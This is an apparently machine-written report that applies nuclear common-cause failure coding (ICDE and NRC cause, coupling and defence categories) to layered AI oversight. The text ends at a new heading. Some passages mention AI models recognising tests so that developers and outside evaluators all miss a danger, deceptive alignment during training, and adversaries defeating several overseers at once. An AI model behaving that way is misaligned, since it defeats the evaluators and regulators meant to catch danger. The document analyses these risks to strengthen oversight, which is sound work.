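# Using nuclear common-cause failure categories to find shared weaknesses in AI oversight

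## Why several overseers can miss the same danger

In reliability engineering, a common-cause failure is the failure, or partial failure, of two or more components at about the same time because of one shared cause. Nuclear safety agencies have collected examples for decades because a reactor's safety depends on backup equipment, such as spare pumps, diesel generators and valves. Although backups help a great deal when a single unit breaks down, they hardly help when all the units fail together.

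Oversight of advanced AI also depends on backups. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) tests a model before releasing it, an outside evaluator may test it again, and a regulator may check what both did. Each is an oversight layer, a body or process whose job is to catch dangerous AI systems or practices. The hope is that one layer will catch what another misses.

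### What a second layer is worth

Suppose two layers of oversight each miss 10% of dangerous systems. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 get past the first layer. If the layers' misses are independent, the second layer misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of the dangerous systems get past both. But if the second layer runs exactly the same tests as the first, it misses the same 100 systems, and the two layers together miss 10%, the same as one layer alone.

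Most real pairs presumably fall between 1% and 10%. Less than 1% is possible if the second layer deliberately looks where the first is weak, but somebody has to know where that is. The general rule is P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed). The last term can be large even when the second layer performs well overall, because an evaluator can have a very low overall miss rate but a very high one on the cases that already fooled the developer.

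If oversight layers fail independently, the chance that all of them miss a danger is the product of their miss rates. A chapter on security in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this rule to any number of layers. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) show how much the result depends on independence. They compare one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, the risk that all of them fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the risk is 10%, ten times that of the single technique.

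Even partly correlated failures can make the combined risk much higher than it would be if the failures were independent. Suppose ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, and a tenth of each technique's failures come from a cause that makes all ten fail at once. The probability of that shared failure alone is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, a hundred million times the probability that all ten would fail independently.

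### What counts as a common-cause failure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets out its version of these ideas in NRC's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System*, a coding manual that Idaho National Laboratory prepared for it. Two events A and B are dependent when P(A and B) differs from P(A) × P(B). For safety equipment the worrying direction is upward, with joint failures more frequent than the product. Dependence alone doesn't make a common-cause failure, though. The manual has four criteria:

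1. Two or more components fail or work below standard, or have a flaw that would have made them fail if the plant had called on them.
2. They do so within a period short enough to put the plant's safety task in doubt.
3. The failures result from a single shared cause and coupling mechanism.
4. The failures lie inside the boundary that analysts have drawn around the component.

The first criterion matters more for overseers than it may seem, because a scheme that counted only actual disasters would have almost no cases to record. Most safety equipment stands idle, so a flaw can sit in two valves for months before a test or an emergency exposes it. An evaluator's blind spot likewise goes unnoticed until a model arrives with the dangerous ability that the evaluator can't detect.

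The fourth criterion excludes functional dependencies, which are built-in links where one component cannot work unless another does. For example, if two pumps stop because they share an electrical supply outside the pumps' boundary, analysts model that link separately.

The other main scheme comes from the International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE). It defines a common-cause failure as a dependent failure in which two or more fault states exist together, or within a short time, as the direct result of a shared cause (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026, *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*). The project also records a wider class of events, in which components have only degraded or begun to fail. For these events, the impairments must exist over a relevant interval, which ICDE sets at two inspection periods, or one scheduled outage period if the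 inspection interval is unknown. So "at about the same time" means that the bad states overlap, even if the components went wrong on different days.

### Why it happened, and why it happened twice

The NRC illustrates the difference between causes and couplings with two relief valves, which should open automatically when pressure gets too high. Both fail to open at the required pressure because their setpoints, the pressures at which they open, are too high. Each valve failed because somebody made a mistake in setting it. That mistake is the event cause, the direct reason a component failed. The NRC calls this the "proximate cause", and older ICDE guidelines call it the "root cause", but that term is better kept for the most basic reason for a failure, whose correction would prevent a recurrence.

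The mistake is enough to explain one bad valve, but both were bad because the same crew calibrated them. Two separate crews might have made the same mistake, but only by coincidence. The shared crew is the coupling factor here. A coupling factor is anything components have in common that lets one cause affect several of them, such as a design, procedure, location or crew.

A defence is a measure that removes a cause of failure or breaks a coupling factor. Better training for the crew addresses the cause, and assigning a different crew to the second valve breaks the coupling. According to the NRC, defences against causes make each component more reliable but need not reduce the share of failures that have a common cause. If a plant has 100 valve failures from calibration errors, ten of them common-cause, and training halves every kind of calibration error, it will have 50 failures, of which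 five, still a tenth, are common-cause.

Nuclear analysts call that share the beta factor, β, in their simplest model. If each layer has a miss rate p, the chance that two layers both miss is βp + ((1 − β)p)². The invented figures below compare the two kinds of defence, first for mediocre layers and then for good ones.

| Starting point | Do nothing | Halve each layer's miss rate | Break the coupling |
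|---|---|---|---|
| Each layer misses 10%, a tenth of misses common | 1.81% | 0.70% | 1.00% |
| Each layer misses 1%, a tenth of misses common | 0.108% | 0.052% | 0.010% |

Improving the layers reduces risk more for the mediocre pair, but for the good pair breaking the coupling is better by a factor of five, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from common-cause failures. So the nuclear lesson does not mean that breaking the coupling is always better. Nobody has reliable values of p or β for AI overseers, so it is unknown which row they are in, but the coupling matters more as the individual overseers improve.

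### Who keeps the records

Several member countries of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency started ICDE in 1994 because the events it records are rare. It has run under the agency since 1997. Chatri and colleagues put the frequency of an ICDE event at about 0.010 a year for a group of similar components, or roughly one per group per century. A country with few reactors could wait a very long time for enough events to learn from.

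Nine countries now take part in the ICDE Project, with 202 reactor units between them, about 48% of the world's total. In most of these countries, the nuclear regulator supplies the data. The consultancy AFRY runs the database as operating agent, and the current term ends on 31 December 2026, according to the ICDE Project's *Project introduction* (2023). A country that submits its complete experience with diesel generators for 1990 to 2010, for example, gets everybody's diesel data for those years, however few reactors it has or events it saw. Rewarding completeness is sensible because countries may be tempted to leave out embarrassing cases.

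The NRC keeps the second database, which covers US plants, with Idaho National Laboratory. The NRC also represents the United States in ICDE, so the two databases are not independent, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

### What researchers have found about AI safety layers

The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers as adopting "defence-in-depth" to limit the impact of any single safeguard's failure. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe this approach as a stack of protections in which a later one may still prevent harm after an earlier one has failed (quoted by the law firm Hogan Lovells). They illustrate it with a Swiss cheese diagram, in which every slice has holes and harm gets through only where the holes line up (described in Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to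 fool AI*).

In the same edition, Bengio and colleagues write that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will behave well for both the developer's testers and the outside evaluator if it recognises both sets of tests, so they could both miss the same danger.

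Dung and Mai examined which of seven failure modes each of seven alignment techniques (methods for making an AI system pursue what people intend) is vulnerable to. To their knowledge, nobody had directly studied these shared weaknesses before. One of the failure modes is deceptive alignment, in which a system pretends during training to share human goals. Three techniques that are easy to add to current models share almost all their failure modes: training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger system. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the standard training pipeline that all three use. In nuclear terms, deceptive alignment would be a cause and the common pipeline a coupling factor, though Dung and Mai do not separate the two.

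Their more hopeful result is that two methods have mostly different weaknesses: AI debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations. Both remain vulnerable to dangerous generalisation from training to new situations.

Dung and Mai's analysis rests on reasoned judgement, and they call it exploratory. A mark in their table means that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under some condition, so two marks in one column show that two techniques could fail together, but not how often they would. The table and text also disagree about iterated amplification, where people break hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs. The table treats deception and collusion as no problem for the technique, while the text says it may be prone to both. To keep the analysis focused, Dung and Mai exclude safety evaluations,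 monitoring and governance controls, which leaves out the overseers.

Dung told the online magazine Foom that there "has not been much systematic thinking" about what defence in depth requires. A commenter on the article objected that the whole exercise misses the point, since an intelligent adversary can make normally unrelated failures happen at the same moment. Correlations measured on accidents do reveal little about failures that somebody engineers. But identifying what overseers have in common still seems useful, because an adversary looking for one move that defeats three of them would start there. Nuclear records consist largely of mishaps, however, so a checklist built on them will be biased towards accidental failures.

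Most of the measured evidence comes from software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had people independently write programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. The paper also cites a preprint in which Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve AI models on 224 programming problems. Different models failed the same tests far more often than independent failures would predict, and a majority vote among five gave less than half the reliability gain that would be expected with independent failures.

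Overseers can miss the same danger without any contact between them, because some dangers are hard for all of them to detect. Suppose a tenth of dangers are hard, and each of two oversight layers misses 55% of those and 5% of the rest. Each layer then misses 10% of dangers overall. Even if the layers' misses are independent within the hard group and within the rest, both layers miss 3.25% of dangers, more than three times the 1% expected from multiplying their overall miss rates.

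There is less evidence about institutional overseers. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) covers 480 AI incidents, of which 47 (9.8%) breached two or more regulatory frameworks, and concludes that having several frameworks does not provide a safety net by default. These figures don't show whether regulators miss things for the same reason, because an incident that breaches only one framework may fall outside the scope of the others, and regulators with different subjects aren't backups for each other. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) makes a philosophical argument that governance checks that now work largely independently would lose that independence if AI systems far outstripped their overseers, because several of the checks share a prerequisite. Legitimacy, for example, depends on the overseer being able to understand the AI's reasoning.

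### The nuclear categories and AI

Researchers have applied other nuclear safety methods to AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a framework that adapts probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates accident risk from the ways components can fail, and gives bands of risk instead of exact probabilities. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) applies strategies that don't need probabilities, such as compartmentalisation, to products built on language models. Both deal with hazards in the AI system itself.

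Two web pages come closer. *Common Cause Failure*, on a personal wiki, applies nuclear defences to groups of cooperating language models, with different models standing in for diverse equipment and separate context windows for physical separation. It rates using different models as only a partial defence, because they share sources of training data. Since nobody can yet measure how far the models' errors coincide, it advises treating the whole group as a single adviser and relying on human oversight as the independent barrier. That leaves open whether the human barriers are independent of one another. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Correlated Failure Modeling* pairs nuclear cause categories with AI counterparts (a manufacturing defect becomes contaminated training data), but one of its references is labelled "hypothetical paper", so it is evidence of little more than that someone has had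 the idea.

No reviewed study seems to have applied either nuclear coding scheme to the bodies that oversee AI, so the translation below is new and untested. It turns the nuclear coupling categories into questions about pairs of overseers. The test is whether those questions reveal ties that a study of one institution at a time would miss.

The work starts with the categories and the record of nuclear events behind them. In step one, the analyst defines which layers back each other up, on what task, and what counts as a failure. In step two, the analyst checks those layers for shared tests, tools and information, and in step three for shared timing, procedures, people and surroundings. The remaining work covers ties that nuclear engineers never needed a category for, a trial on real events to see whether separate analysts code them the same way, and a comparison with institution-by-institution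 analysis.

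## The cause and coupling categories in the two nuclear schemes

Analysts choose an event's cause and its coupling factor from two separate lists of codes. The questions for AI overseers will come from the coupling codes, but the cause codes need explaining too, because the two kinds of code are easy to confuse.

The ICDE codes below come from the Nuclear Energy Agency's (NEA) *General Coding Guidelines* (2012), which the agency dates to October 2011. The NRC's cause codes appear in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (2026) by Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, engineers from the reactor maker Westinghouse and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US electricity industry's research body.

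### One failure, several causes

The NRC's manual describes a pump that fails because of high humidity, which is the event cause, or "proximate cause" in the NRC's terms. Maintenance workers had earlier failed to seal the pump's control cabinet properly, and then a steam leak made the room humid. The NRC calls the badly sealed cabinet a conditioning event, meaning something that makes a component more prone to fail without making it fail. The steam leak is the trigger event, which sets off the failure.

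The pump would probably have kept running if the cabinet had been sealed or there had been no leak. Wishart and colleagues speculate that the leak itself could have come from a flaw in the pipe, wear, or a flange that somebody had not tightened enough.

The NRC's database allows only one cause per event, and analysts usually enter the proximate cause. They would file this pump under environment, so a later search for maintenance errors would not return it. Wishart and colleagues warn that a proximate cause may be only a symptom, which makes it a poor guide to what a plant should fix. Analysts often have nothing better to enter, because the plants' failure reports frequently omit the root cause. Sometimes nobody could determine it, and sometimes the investigation was unfinished when the report was due.

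ICDE's analysts also choose a single cause code, but they describe conditioning and trigger events in a text field. When a failure has several levels of cause, they choose the level that the components share. If the components share every level, they choose the one that is easiest to identify.

Suppose two pumps in separate rooms fail from humidity, one after a steam leak and the other after a water pipe bursts, and one crew had left both control cabinets unsealed. Only the crew's mistake is common to both failures, so the analyst enters a human or maintenance code. If the pumps were instead in one room and a single steam leak reached both, the leak, the humidity and the crew's mistake would all be shared. Humidity is the easiest of these to identify, so the analyst would enter the environmental code, and the cause field would not record the crew's mistake.

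### The cause codes

ICDE has nine cause codes and the NRC has sixteen. The table matches them by their definitions and is not an official conversion. Some examples come from the guidelines or from Wishart and colleagues, and the rest are simple illustrations.

| ICDE code | What it covers | Closest NRC codes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Inadequate design, manufacture or construction | DE (design), DM (manufacturing), DC (construction or installation) | Because of a poor design, the steam flow oscillates and hammers the discs of three valves against their seats |
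| A | Abnormal environmental stress | EA (ambient), EE (extreme) | Debris blocks the intake for cooling water |
| H | Human actions, including failure to follow a procedure | HA (accidental action), HP (failure to follow procedure) | A technician skips a step while calibrating two relief valves |
| M | Maintenance problems that fit neither H nor P | HM (inadequate maintenance) | Mechanics use too little grease on two motors |
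| P | Ambiguous, incomplete or wrong procedures | PA (inadequate procedure) | Poor repair instructions lead mechanics to misalign the hinge pins of two valves |
| I | Faults inside the component | IC (internal part), IE (internal environment), IW (age or wear) | Corrosion weakens a pump's shaft |
| C | The state of another component | EC (state of other component) | A diesel generator stops because its fuel tank is empty |
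| O | A known cause that fits no other code | OT (other), IQ (setpoint drift) | The pressure at which a relief valve opens drifts upwards |
| U | Unknown cause | OK (unknown) | Two circuit breakers fail to close and inspectors find nothing wrong |

Code C covers only links that a plant's risk model leaves out.

Setpoint drift could also go in row I. The manual lists it as the most frequent use of the "other" group, but a newer grouping classifies it as a component fault. The choice makes little difference, since Wishart and colleagues found no common-cause events under code IQ.

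The differences over human error matter more. ICDE has separate codes for human actions (H), maintenance (M) and procedures (P), while the NRC's manual puts all of these under "operations/human error". Anyone comparing the two databases would have to add up H, M and P first, or human error would look rarer in the international data than in the American data. ICDE also has one design code where the NRC has three, so ICDE's code can't show whether a valve was badly designed or badly made.

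The two schemes can classify the same cause differently. ICDE's guidelines treat vibration as an abnormal environmental stress, but the NRC's manual lists it among causes internal to the component. A pump loosened by its own vibration could therefore count as an environmental failure in one database and an internal failure in the other.

The NRC's data also have more than one grouping of cause codes. The Causal Alpha Factor Method, which Wishart and colleagues review, estimates how often failures spread to several components separately for each kind of cause. It sorts the sixteen codes into component, design, environment, human and other. The manual groups the internal environment with the component's own faults, while this newer method puts it in the environmental group. If hot fluid damages the valve it flows through, for example, the damage is internal in the manual's grouping and environmental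 in the newer one.

Wishart and colleagues object most strongly to the codes for faults inside the component. Plants normally inspect and test safety equipment and replace its parts before it breaks, so when a pump fails from wear, the likely explanation is bad design or installation, or a maintenance programme that missed the wear. "Age or wear" is therefore accurate as a proximate cause but nearly useless as a root cause. In one event, the analysts coded the joint failure as manufacturing, but one of the three individual failures behind it is coded as wear.

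The code for unknown causes covers only two common-cause events, against about 438 independent failures. Wishart and colleagues doubt that this difference is real. Reports on common-cause events may contain more information, or analysts may spend more time on them.

An investigation of AI overseers would probably have the same trouble. If an evaluator misses a dangerous ability because its test was out of date, "out of date" corresponds to wear. The test became outdated because of a decision about how often to renew it, or because nobody made that decision.

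### The coupling codes

ICDE sorts ten specific coupling codes into three families: hardware, operational and environmental. The NRC sorts eleven coupling factors into five classes: quality, design, maintenance, operation and environment. It has one more factor than ICDE has codes because it separates manufacturing quality from installation quality. In the table, the examples for OMS, OMP, OP, EI and EE adapt those in the NEA guidelines.

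| What the components share | ICDE code | NRC class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and internal parts | HC | Design | Two valves have the same undersized spring |
| A design feature of the system around them | HS | Design | Two pumps draw water through one pipe, whose shape traps air |
| Manufacturing quality | HQ | Quality | Ten circuit breakers from one batch contain a badly cast part |
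| Installation or construction quality | HQ | Quality | One contractor mounts two pumps out of line |
| Maintenance or test schedule | OMS | Maintenance | The plant delays maintenance on two generators until both fail |
| Maintenance or test procedure | OMP | Maintenance | A procedure specifies the wrong setpoint for every relief valve |
| Maintenance or test staff | OMF | Maintenance | One crew miscalibrates two valves |
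| Operating procedure | OP | Operation | Operators follow a faulty procedure and run two pumps with the discharge valves closed |
| Operating staff | OF | Operation | One operator switches off both backup pumps by mistake |
| Internal environment | EI | Environment | The fluid that flows through two valves is too hot |
| External environment | EE | Environment | The room that holds two pumps is too hot |
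| Unknown | U | Outside the five classes | The event report mentions two failures and little else |

ICDE also has three general codes, H for hardware, O for operational and E for environmental. An analyst uses a general code when the report has too little detail to pick a specific one, when no specific code fits, or when more than one does.

This rule is convenient for the analyst, but it discards information. An event is coded O if its report lists "poor maintenance" as the cause and gives no details, but also if a thorough report shows that two pumps shared both a faulty procedure and a careless crew. A count of O codes therefore mixes badly documented events with events that have several couplings. The second kind is arguably more worrying, because a new procedure would leave the shared crew in place. A checklist for overseers can avoid the problem by having them record every coupling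 they find, with a separate entry for "not enough information".

Each general code also covers only couplings within one family. The two pumps share a humid room (EE) and the crew that left their cabinets open (OMF), but no general code covers a mix of environmental and operational couplings.

Cause and coupling can easily overlap, as they do with procedures. Code P is for a wrong procedure as the cause, and OMP is for a wrong maintenance procedure as the coupling. If one document gives the wrong setpoint for every valve, it is both the cause of each valve's error and the reason they all share it. The Causal Alpha Factor Method blurs the distinction further, since Wishart and colleagues describe causes as its "coupling factors of interest".

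Still, the distinction between causes and coupling factors is useful. Idaho National Laboratory cross-tabulated the sixteen causes and eleven coupling factors for 434 common-cause events from 1997 to 2020. Most causes occurred with several coupling factors, and each coupling factor occurred with several causes. The laboratory recommended revising the classification so that causes and coupling factors correlate, and Wishart and colleagues treat the mismatch as a sign of inconsistent coding.

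Some of the scatter in the cross-tabulation of cause and coupling codes may be noise. But a perfect match would make one of the two codes redundant, because anyone who knew the cause would already know the coupling. A shared crew can spread a slip, a misread procedure or a bad habit, and a misread procedure can spread through a shared crew or a shared training course. The scatter is roughly what one should expect if the two codes record different things. Analysts giving different codes to the same event would count against the scheme, but a cross-tabulation can't show whether that happens.

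Neither list has a code for belonging to the same organisation. Two pumps in one plant nearly always do, so the code would be useless there. For its study of ICDE events that affected several reactor units, NEA (2022) added a classification with three categories: internal factors (a shared design or organisation), external factors (a physical or environmental connection), and "fleet" events, in which the same or similar failures happened at several sites. The component codes were evidently too narrow for the ties between whole units. Two AI overseers are more like two reactor units than two valves, so applying the component codes directly will probably miss some organisational ties.

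### How ICDE derives a root cause

The 2011 guidelines define the "root cause" field as the most basic reason the component failed, but analysts sometimes enter only the cause that is easiest to identify, as with the two pumps in one room. A reader who takes the field's name literally will overestimate how much the older ICDE records explain.

During the project's seventh phase, ICDE changed its definitions. NEA's *Collection and Analysis of Intersystem Common Cause Failure Events* separates the event cause from the "CCF root cause", the most fundamental reason for the joint failure. Analysts do not read this root cause off the event report. They derive it from three codes that they have already assigned:

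1. the event cause;
2. the coupling factor;
3. the corrective action, meaning what the plant did to prevent the event from happening again.

Depending on the codes, the result can indicate deficiencies in component or system design, in procedures or organisation, or in human actions. One result label is "solely or predominant design", which implies that the codes for one event can indicate more than one type of deficiency.

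Suppose one crew sets two relief valves wrongly. The event cause is a human action and the coupling is the maintenance staff. If the plant retrains the crew and assigns the second valve to somebody else, all three codes point towards human actions. If the plant instead finds that the calibration instructions were ambiguous and rewrites them, the corrective action points towards procedures and the case for a procedural root cause becomes stronger, even though the valves failed in the same way.

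Inferring the root cause from what the plant changed is a reasonable way to recover information that the event cause leaves out. The plant's engineers examined the equipment, and their changes show what they thought had gone wrong. But a plant may choose a repair because it is cheap or quick, or may misdiagnose the fault, and the derived root cause will then partly reflect that choice or mistake. It therefore deserves less confidence than a root cause found by a proper investigation.

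The terms for root causes are still changing. Chatri and colleagues list "failure root causes" and "event root causes" separately in the project's objectives, while the NEA's web page still mentions only the root causes of events. Anyone who quotes an ICDE figure for root causes should check which version of the terms it uses.

### The defences

The table shows whether each kind of defence on the NRC's list acts on the cause, the coupling or either. ICDE has no separate list of defences, but its codes for corrective actions overlap with much of the NRC's list, so the table pairs defences and codes with similar meanings and gives illustrative examples.

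| Defence | What it acts on | Closest ICDE corrective action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design control, qualified equipment and quality control | Cause | C (design modification) | Engineers replace a spring that was too weak |
| Procedure review and staff training | Cause | A (administrative or procedure controls), B (specific maintenance or operating practices) | The plant corrects the setpoint in a calibration procedure |
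| Testing and preventive maintenance | Cause | F (test and maintenance policies) | Mechanics replace seals before they wear out |
| Diversity of function, equipment or staff | Cause or coupling | D (diversity) | A second manufacturer supplies half of the valves |
| Barriers | Cause or coupling | E (functional or spatial separation) | A wall separates two pumps, so one steam leak can't reach both |
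| Staggered testing and maintenance | Coupling | F (test and maintenance policies) | Crews service the two generators in different weeks |

ICDE has three more codes, for fixing the component (G), for other actions (O) and for unknown ones (U). A repair alone (G) may not remove the cause or break the coupling. If a plant only resets two miscalibrated valves, the same crew can miscalibrate them again next year. Code F includes better maintenance, which acts on causes, as well as staggered schedules and different staff, which act on couplings. A count of F codes therefore won't show whether plants have been breaking couplings or only improving their maintenance.

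The NRC considers a defence against coupling easier to assess than a defence against a cause, because the coupling is more apparent and so easier to interrupt. For example, an analyst can check the rota to see whether two relief valves depend on the same crew. Judging whether training will prevent calibration errors is harder, because the analyst has to know why the crew made them, and the failure report may not include the reason.

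The main reason to build a checklist for AI oversight from the coupling codes is that they can be applied before anything has failed. For example, anyone with access to the records can check whether two evaluators use the same test set. A cause code describes a failure that has already happened, and there are few documented cases in which several AI overseers missed the same danger.

But shared features are not always "readily apparent." The NEA study of failures that crossed from one plant system to another found that different components can still contain the same parts. For example, different systems can contain the same type of circuit breaker, and a fault in that type can disable them all. A buyer who compared only the names on the equipment would miss this. Similarly, two evaluators may use differently named tests that draw on the same collection of questions, so a checklist has to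 cover the tests' contents as well as their titles.

A visible coupling may also be harmless. Two pumps in the same room share an external environment every day, and nearly every day nothing goes wrong. The codes help an analyst decide where to look for trouble, but the analyst still has to judge which cause could act through a coupling and whether it would disable both components.

### Where the schemes came from

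The two lists are similar partly because both draw on earlier work. In the 1980s, EPRI's *Study of common cause failures* proposed a classification system for events and reported that seven participants had tried it on data, with results it called very encouraging. EPRI and the NRC then sponsored NUREG/CR-4780, a guide to analysing common-cause failures. Its appendices included a classification system, with categories for causes and diagrams that traced causes to their effects.

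*A database of common-cause events for risk and reliability applications* enlarged the set of recorded events and the range of components, and gave examples of how to use them with that guide. NUREG/CR-5460 developed the "cause-defence" approach for identifying which defences would work against which causes. In November 1998, NUREG/CR-5485 combined the procedures from the NRC's earlier reports into guidance for people who build risk models. The NRC published its coding manual, NUREG/CR-6268, the same year and a revised edition in September 2007.

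ICDE's founders could draw on this work. The 2011 guidelines quote their definition of a common-cause failure from the 1998 edition of the NRC's manual and translate some of ICDE's scores into the NRC's numbers. The NEA first published the guidelines in January 2004. The revision log up to 2010 mentions changes to the time scores, the definition of a complete failure and the instructions for particular components, but none to the list of cause or coupling codes.

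Since then the project has changed its terms for causes, as described above, and widened what it collects. Chatri and colleagues report two new types of event, one of which involves digital instruments and controls. In the other, called a "cross-component" event, a subtle dependency contributes to failures in components of different types, such as equipment that shares an electrical supply or connected piping. The database has only nine cross-component events so far. They are especially relevant to AI oversight because a developer's test team and a regulator are very different kinds of overseer, and the guidelines otherwise deal with groups of similar or identical components.

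NEA's web page *International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* gives the current edition of the guidelines as Issue 5, dated April 2026. The page describes the guidelines as continually revised but doesn't list what changed in Issue 5. The tables above use the 2011 codes, so anyone coding new events to match the current ICDE database should check the codes against Issue 5 first.

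## What decades of coded nuclear events have shown

The ICDE database held 2,197 events when Chatri and colleagues described it in July 2026. ICDE classes 173 of them as complete common-cause failures, meaning every component in the group failed, and another 267 as partial failures, meaning at least two components failed but not all. The other 1,757, four-fifths of the total, were less severe, such as worn bearings in two pumps that still ran.

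The project's rate of about 0.010 events a year per group comes from dividing these events by 209,430 group-years. A group-year is one group of similar components watched for one year. The same calculation gives about one complete failure per group every 1,200 years. Rates differ widely between types of equipment, as shown in the last column of the table, which divides each type's events by its group-years.

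| Component type | Events | Complete failures | Group-years | Events per group-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifugal pumps | 460 | 48 | 40,242 | 0.011 |
| Diesel generators | 394 | 36 | 7,259 | 0.054 |
| Motor-operated valves | 200 | 10 | 32,497 | 0.006 |
| Heat exchangers | 59 | 4 | 16,997 | 0.003 |
| Digital instruments and controls | 10 | 5 | 59 | 0.169 |
| All types in the database | 2,197 | 173 | 209,430 | 0.010 |

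Diesel generators have had common-cause failures about 16 times as often as heat exchangers. Some differences in the data may come from reporting, since Chatri and colleagues warn that one country may require plants to report a minor impairment that another country ignores. Either way, a rate that doesn't apply to both heat exchangers and diesel generators can't be used to estimate how often a developer's test team and a regulator will miss the same danger.

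### Human error and the worst failures

Chatri and colleagues report that complete failures come mostly from human action in design or operation, not from manufacturing faults, and they single this out as a finding that would have been impossible without pooled data. They give no breakdown of complete failures by cause. The claim is also broader than it sounds, because people are responsible for nearly every bad design. ICDE uses one code for both design and manufacture, so the cause codes alone can't separate design errors from manufacturing faults.

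The part about operation has firmer support. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Collection and Analysis of Common-Cause Pre-Initiator Human Failure Events* (2025) covers human errors made before any accident begins, such as leaving a valve shut after maintenance. To find candidates, the analysts first used only the codes. The event cause had to be human action, maintenance or procedure, and the coupling factor had to be operational. This selected 397 of 1,709 events, or 23%. (The analysts evidently worked from an earlier state of the database.)

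The selected events made up 64 of the 137 complete failures (47%) but only 333 of the 1,572 less severe events (21%). If human error were unrelated to severity, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about three times in ten billion. The selected events included eight of the nine complete failures of motor-operated valves.

One plausible reason is that errors of this kind tend to disable a component outright. A valve that somebody forgot to reopen stays shut, whereas a corroding valve gets worse over months and an inspector may notice. Crews also tend to apply the same procedure to every component in the group. But plants may leave out human slips that had little effect, which would make human error look more severe than it is.

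The analysts then studied 51 complete failures in two workshops, after dropping events from countries that had left the project and adding a few others. They concluded that the root cause was deficient procedures in 39 (76%) and human actions in the other 12. The 76% doesn't apply to all complete failures, because the analysts had selected for human error by excluding every event with a hardware or environmental coupling.

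The figure also depends on how ICDE derives root causes. By event cause alone, 26 of the 51 events came from human actions, 24 from inadequate procedures and one from a maintenance problem. Procedures become the most common root cause only when the coupling factor and the corrective action are counted too, and in 23 events the plant responded by changing its administrative or procedural controls. Some of those procedures were surely bad, but plants may also have chosen this fix because rewriting a document is easy. The Nuclear Energy Agency itself warns that an investigation may stop at an inadequate procedure when a closer look would show that the organisation had failed to support its workers.

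In 18 of the 51 events, about a third, the coupling was only the general operational code, which doesn't show what the components shared.

The event descriptions are more informative. At one plant, staff ran two independent tests at the same time, which left both pumps that remove leftover heat from the reactor unavailable. At another, workers covered two pump motors with plastic during building work nearby, which could have stopped them from cooling. In a third event, staff isolated all the tanks of emergency boron solution while the plant still needed them, even though the safety engineer had advised opening the valves.

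No coupling code covers cases where people overrode good advice. This gap would matter a great deal in AI oversight, because an evaluator missing a danger and others ignoring an evaluator's warning require different remedies.

Plants discovered eight of the 51 failures only when they needed the equipment. Errors in maintenance and testing tended to stay hidden longer than errors in operation, which is a problem because testing is meant to find hidden faults.

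### Failures that crossed from one system to another

Most ICDE work concerns groups of similar components within one system, such as the four pumps that feed one cooling circuit. NEA looked for cases where a single failure mechanism affected different systems, which is closer to the situation of AI overseers. It identified 25 such events out of about 1,800.

To find events that affected several systems, the analysts searched four text fields for phrases like "other system" and "also affected", added events that colleagues had previously marked as affecting several systems, and asked member countries for more. At a workshop in October 2018, risk specialists from the Nordic countries concluded that only the descriptive text identified such events, because the data collection had no field for the dependency between systems. A keyword search will miss an event if its author looked at only one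 system and so had no reason to mention others, so the true number is probably higher.

On the other hand, not all 25 are clear cases:

| What the analysts found | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several systems failed or degraded at about the same time | 11 | Incompatible greases got mixed in the bearings of pumps in two safety systems |
| Several systems had the same problem, but less severely or further apart in time | 4 | Plates corroded in two battery systems |
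| One system failed, and the mechanism could have reached others | 4 | Eels blocked a cooling system |
| Several groups failed within one system | 6 | Operators made errors while switching between feedwater pumps |

Only the 11 events in the top row, about 0.6% of the database, clearly crossed a system boundary. The six in the bottom row don't meet the study's own definition, but the analysts kept them because risk models usually leave out dependencies between groups too.

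Hardware was the coupling factor in 17 of the 25 events (68%), operation in six (24%) and the environment in two (8%). But none of the hardware events was a complete failure. Of the three complete failures, two had operational couplings and one had an environmental coupling, in which a large school of fish broke the screens on the cooling-water intakes and clogged the diesel generators' heat exchangers.

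Deficient procedures were the main root cause of four of the eight more severe events, design was the main root cause of three, and one had no main root cause. NEA reports that deficient procedures dominated these events, but eight events are far too few to rank the causes.

Ten of the 25 events received only the general hardware code and two more received only the general operational code, so almost half have no specific coupling recorded.

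The descriptions were more specific, and they show that different components can contain the same part. In one event, pump motors in two systems had cable connectors that couldn't withstand the heat from frequent starts. In another, a certain resistor on the control cards overheated and delayed the start of two pumps in different systems. Risk models normally stop at the level of the pump, so they would miss the shared parts in both events.

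The mixed greases are a stronger example, because grease isn't a part on a drawing and got into both sets of bearings through maintenance.

In one of the complete failures, engineers made a mistake when they changed the start logic of one water system, and pumps in another system then failed to start when the plant needed them. The two systems shared an electrical cubicle, and the analysts thought separate drawing sheets for each system would have prevented the mistake. ICDE has no specific code for a shared drawing. The analysts also describe the event as only a potential cross-system failure in one passage and as an actual one in their summary, so they had trouble classifying it consistently even though they were working on just 25 events.

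They also recorded what had kept some events from getting worse. Somebody heard an odd noise from the pumps with the mixed greases during a routine test. After staff found a weak locking pin in one valve, they inspected other valves of the same design and found more weak pins. An AI evaluator that finds a gap in its tests could likewise prompt other evaluators to check theirs by reporting it to them.

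### Looking for poor safety culture

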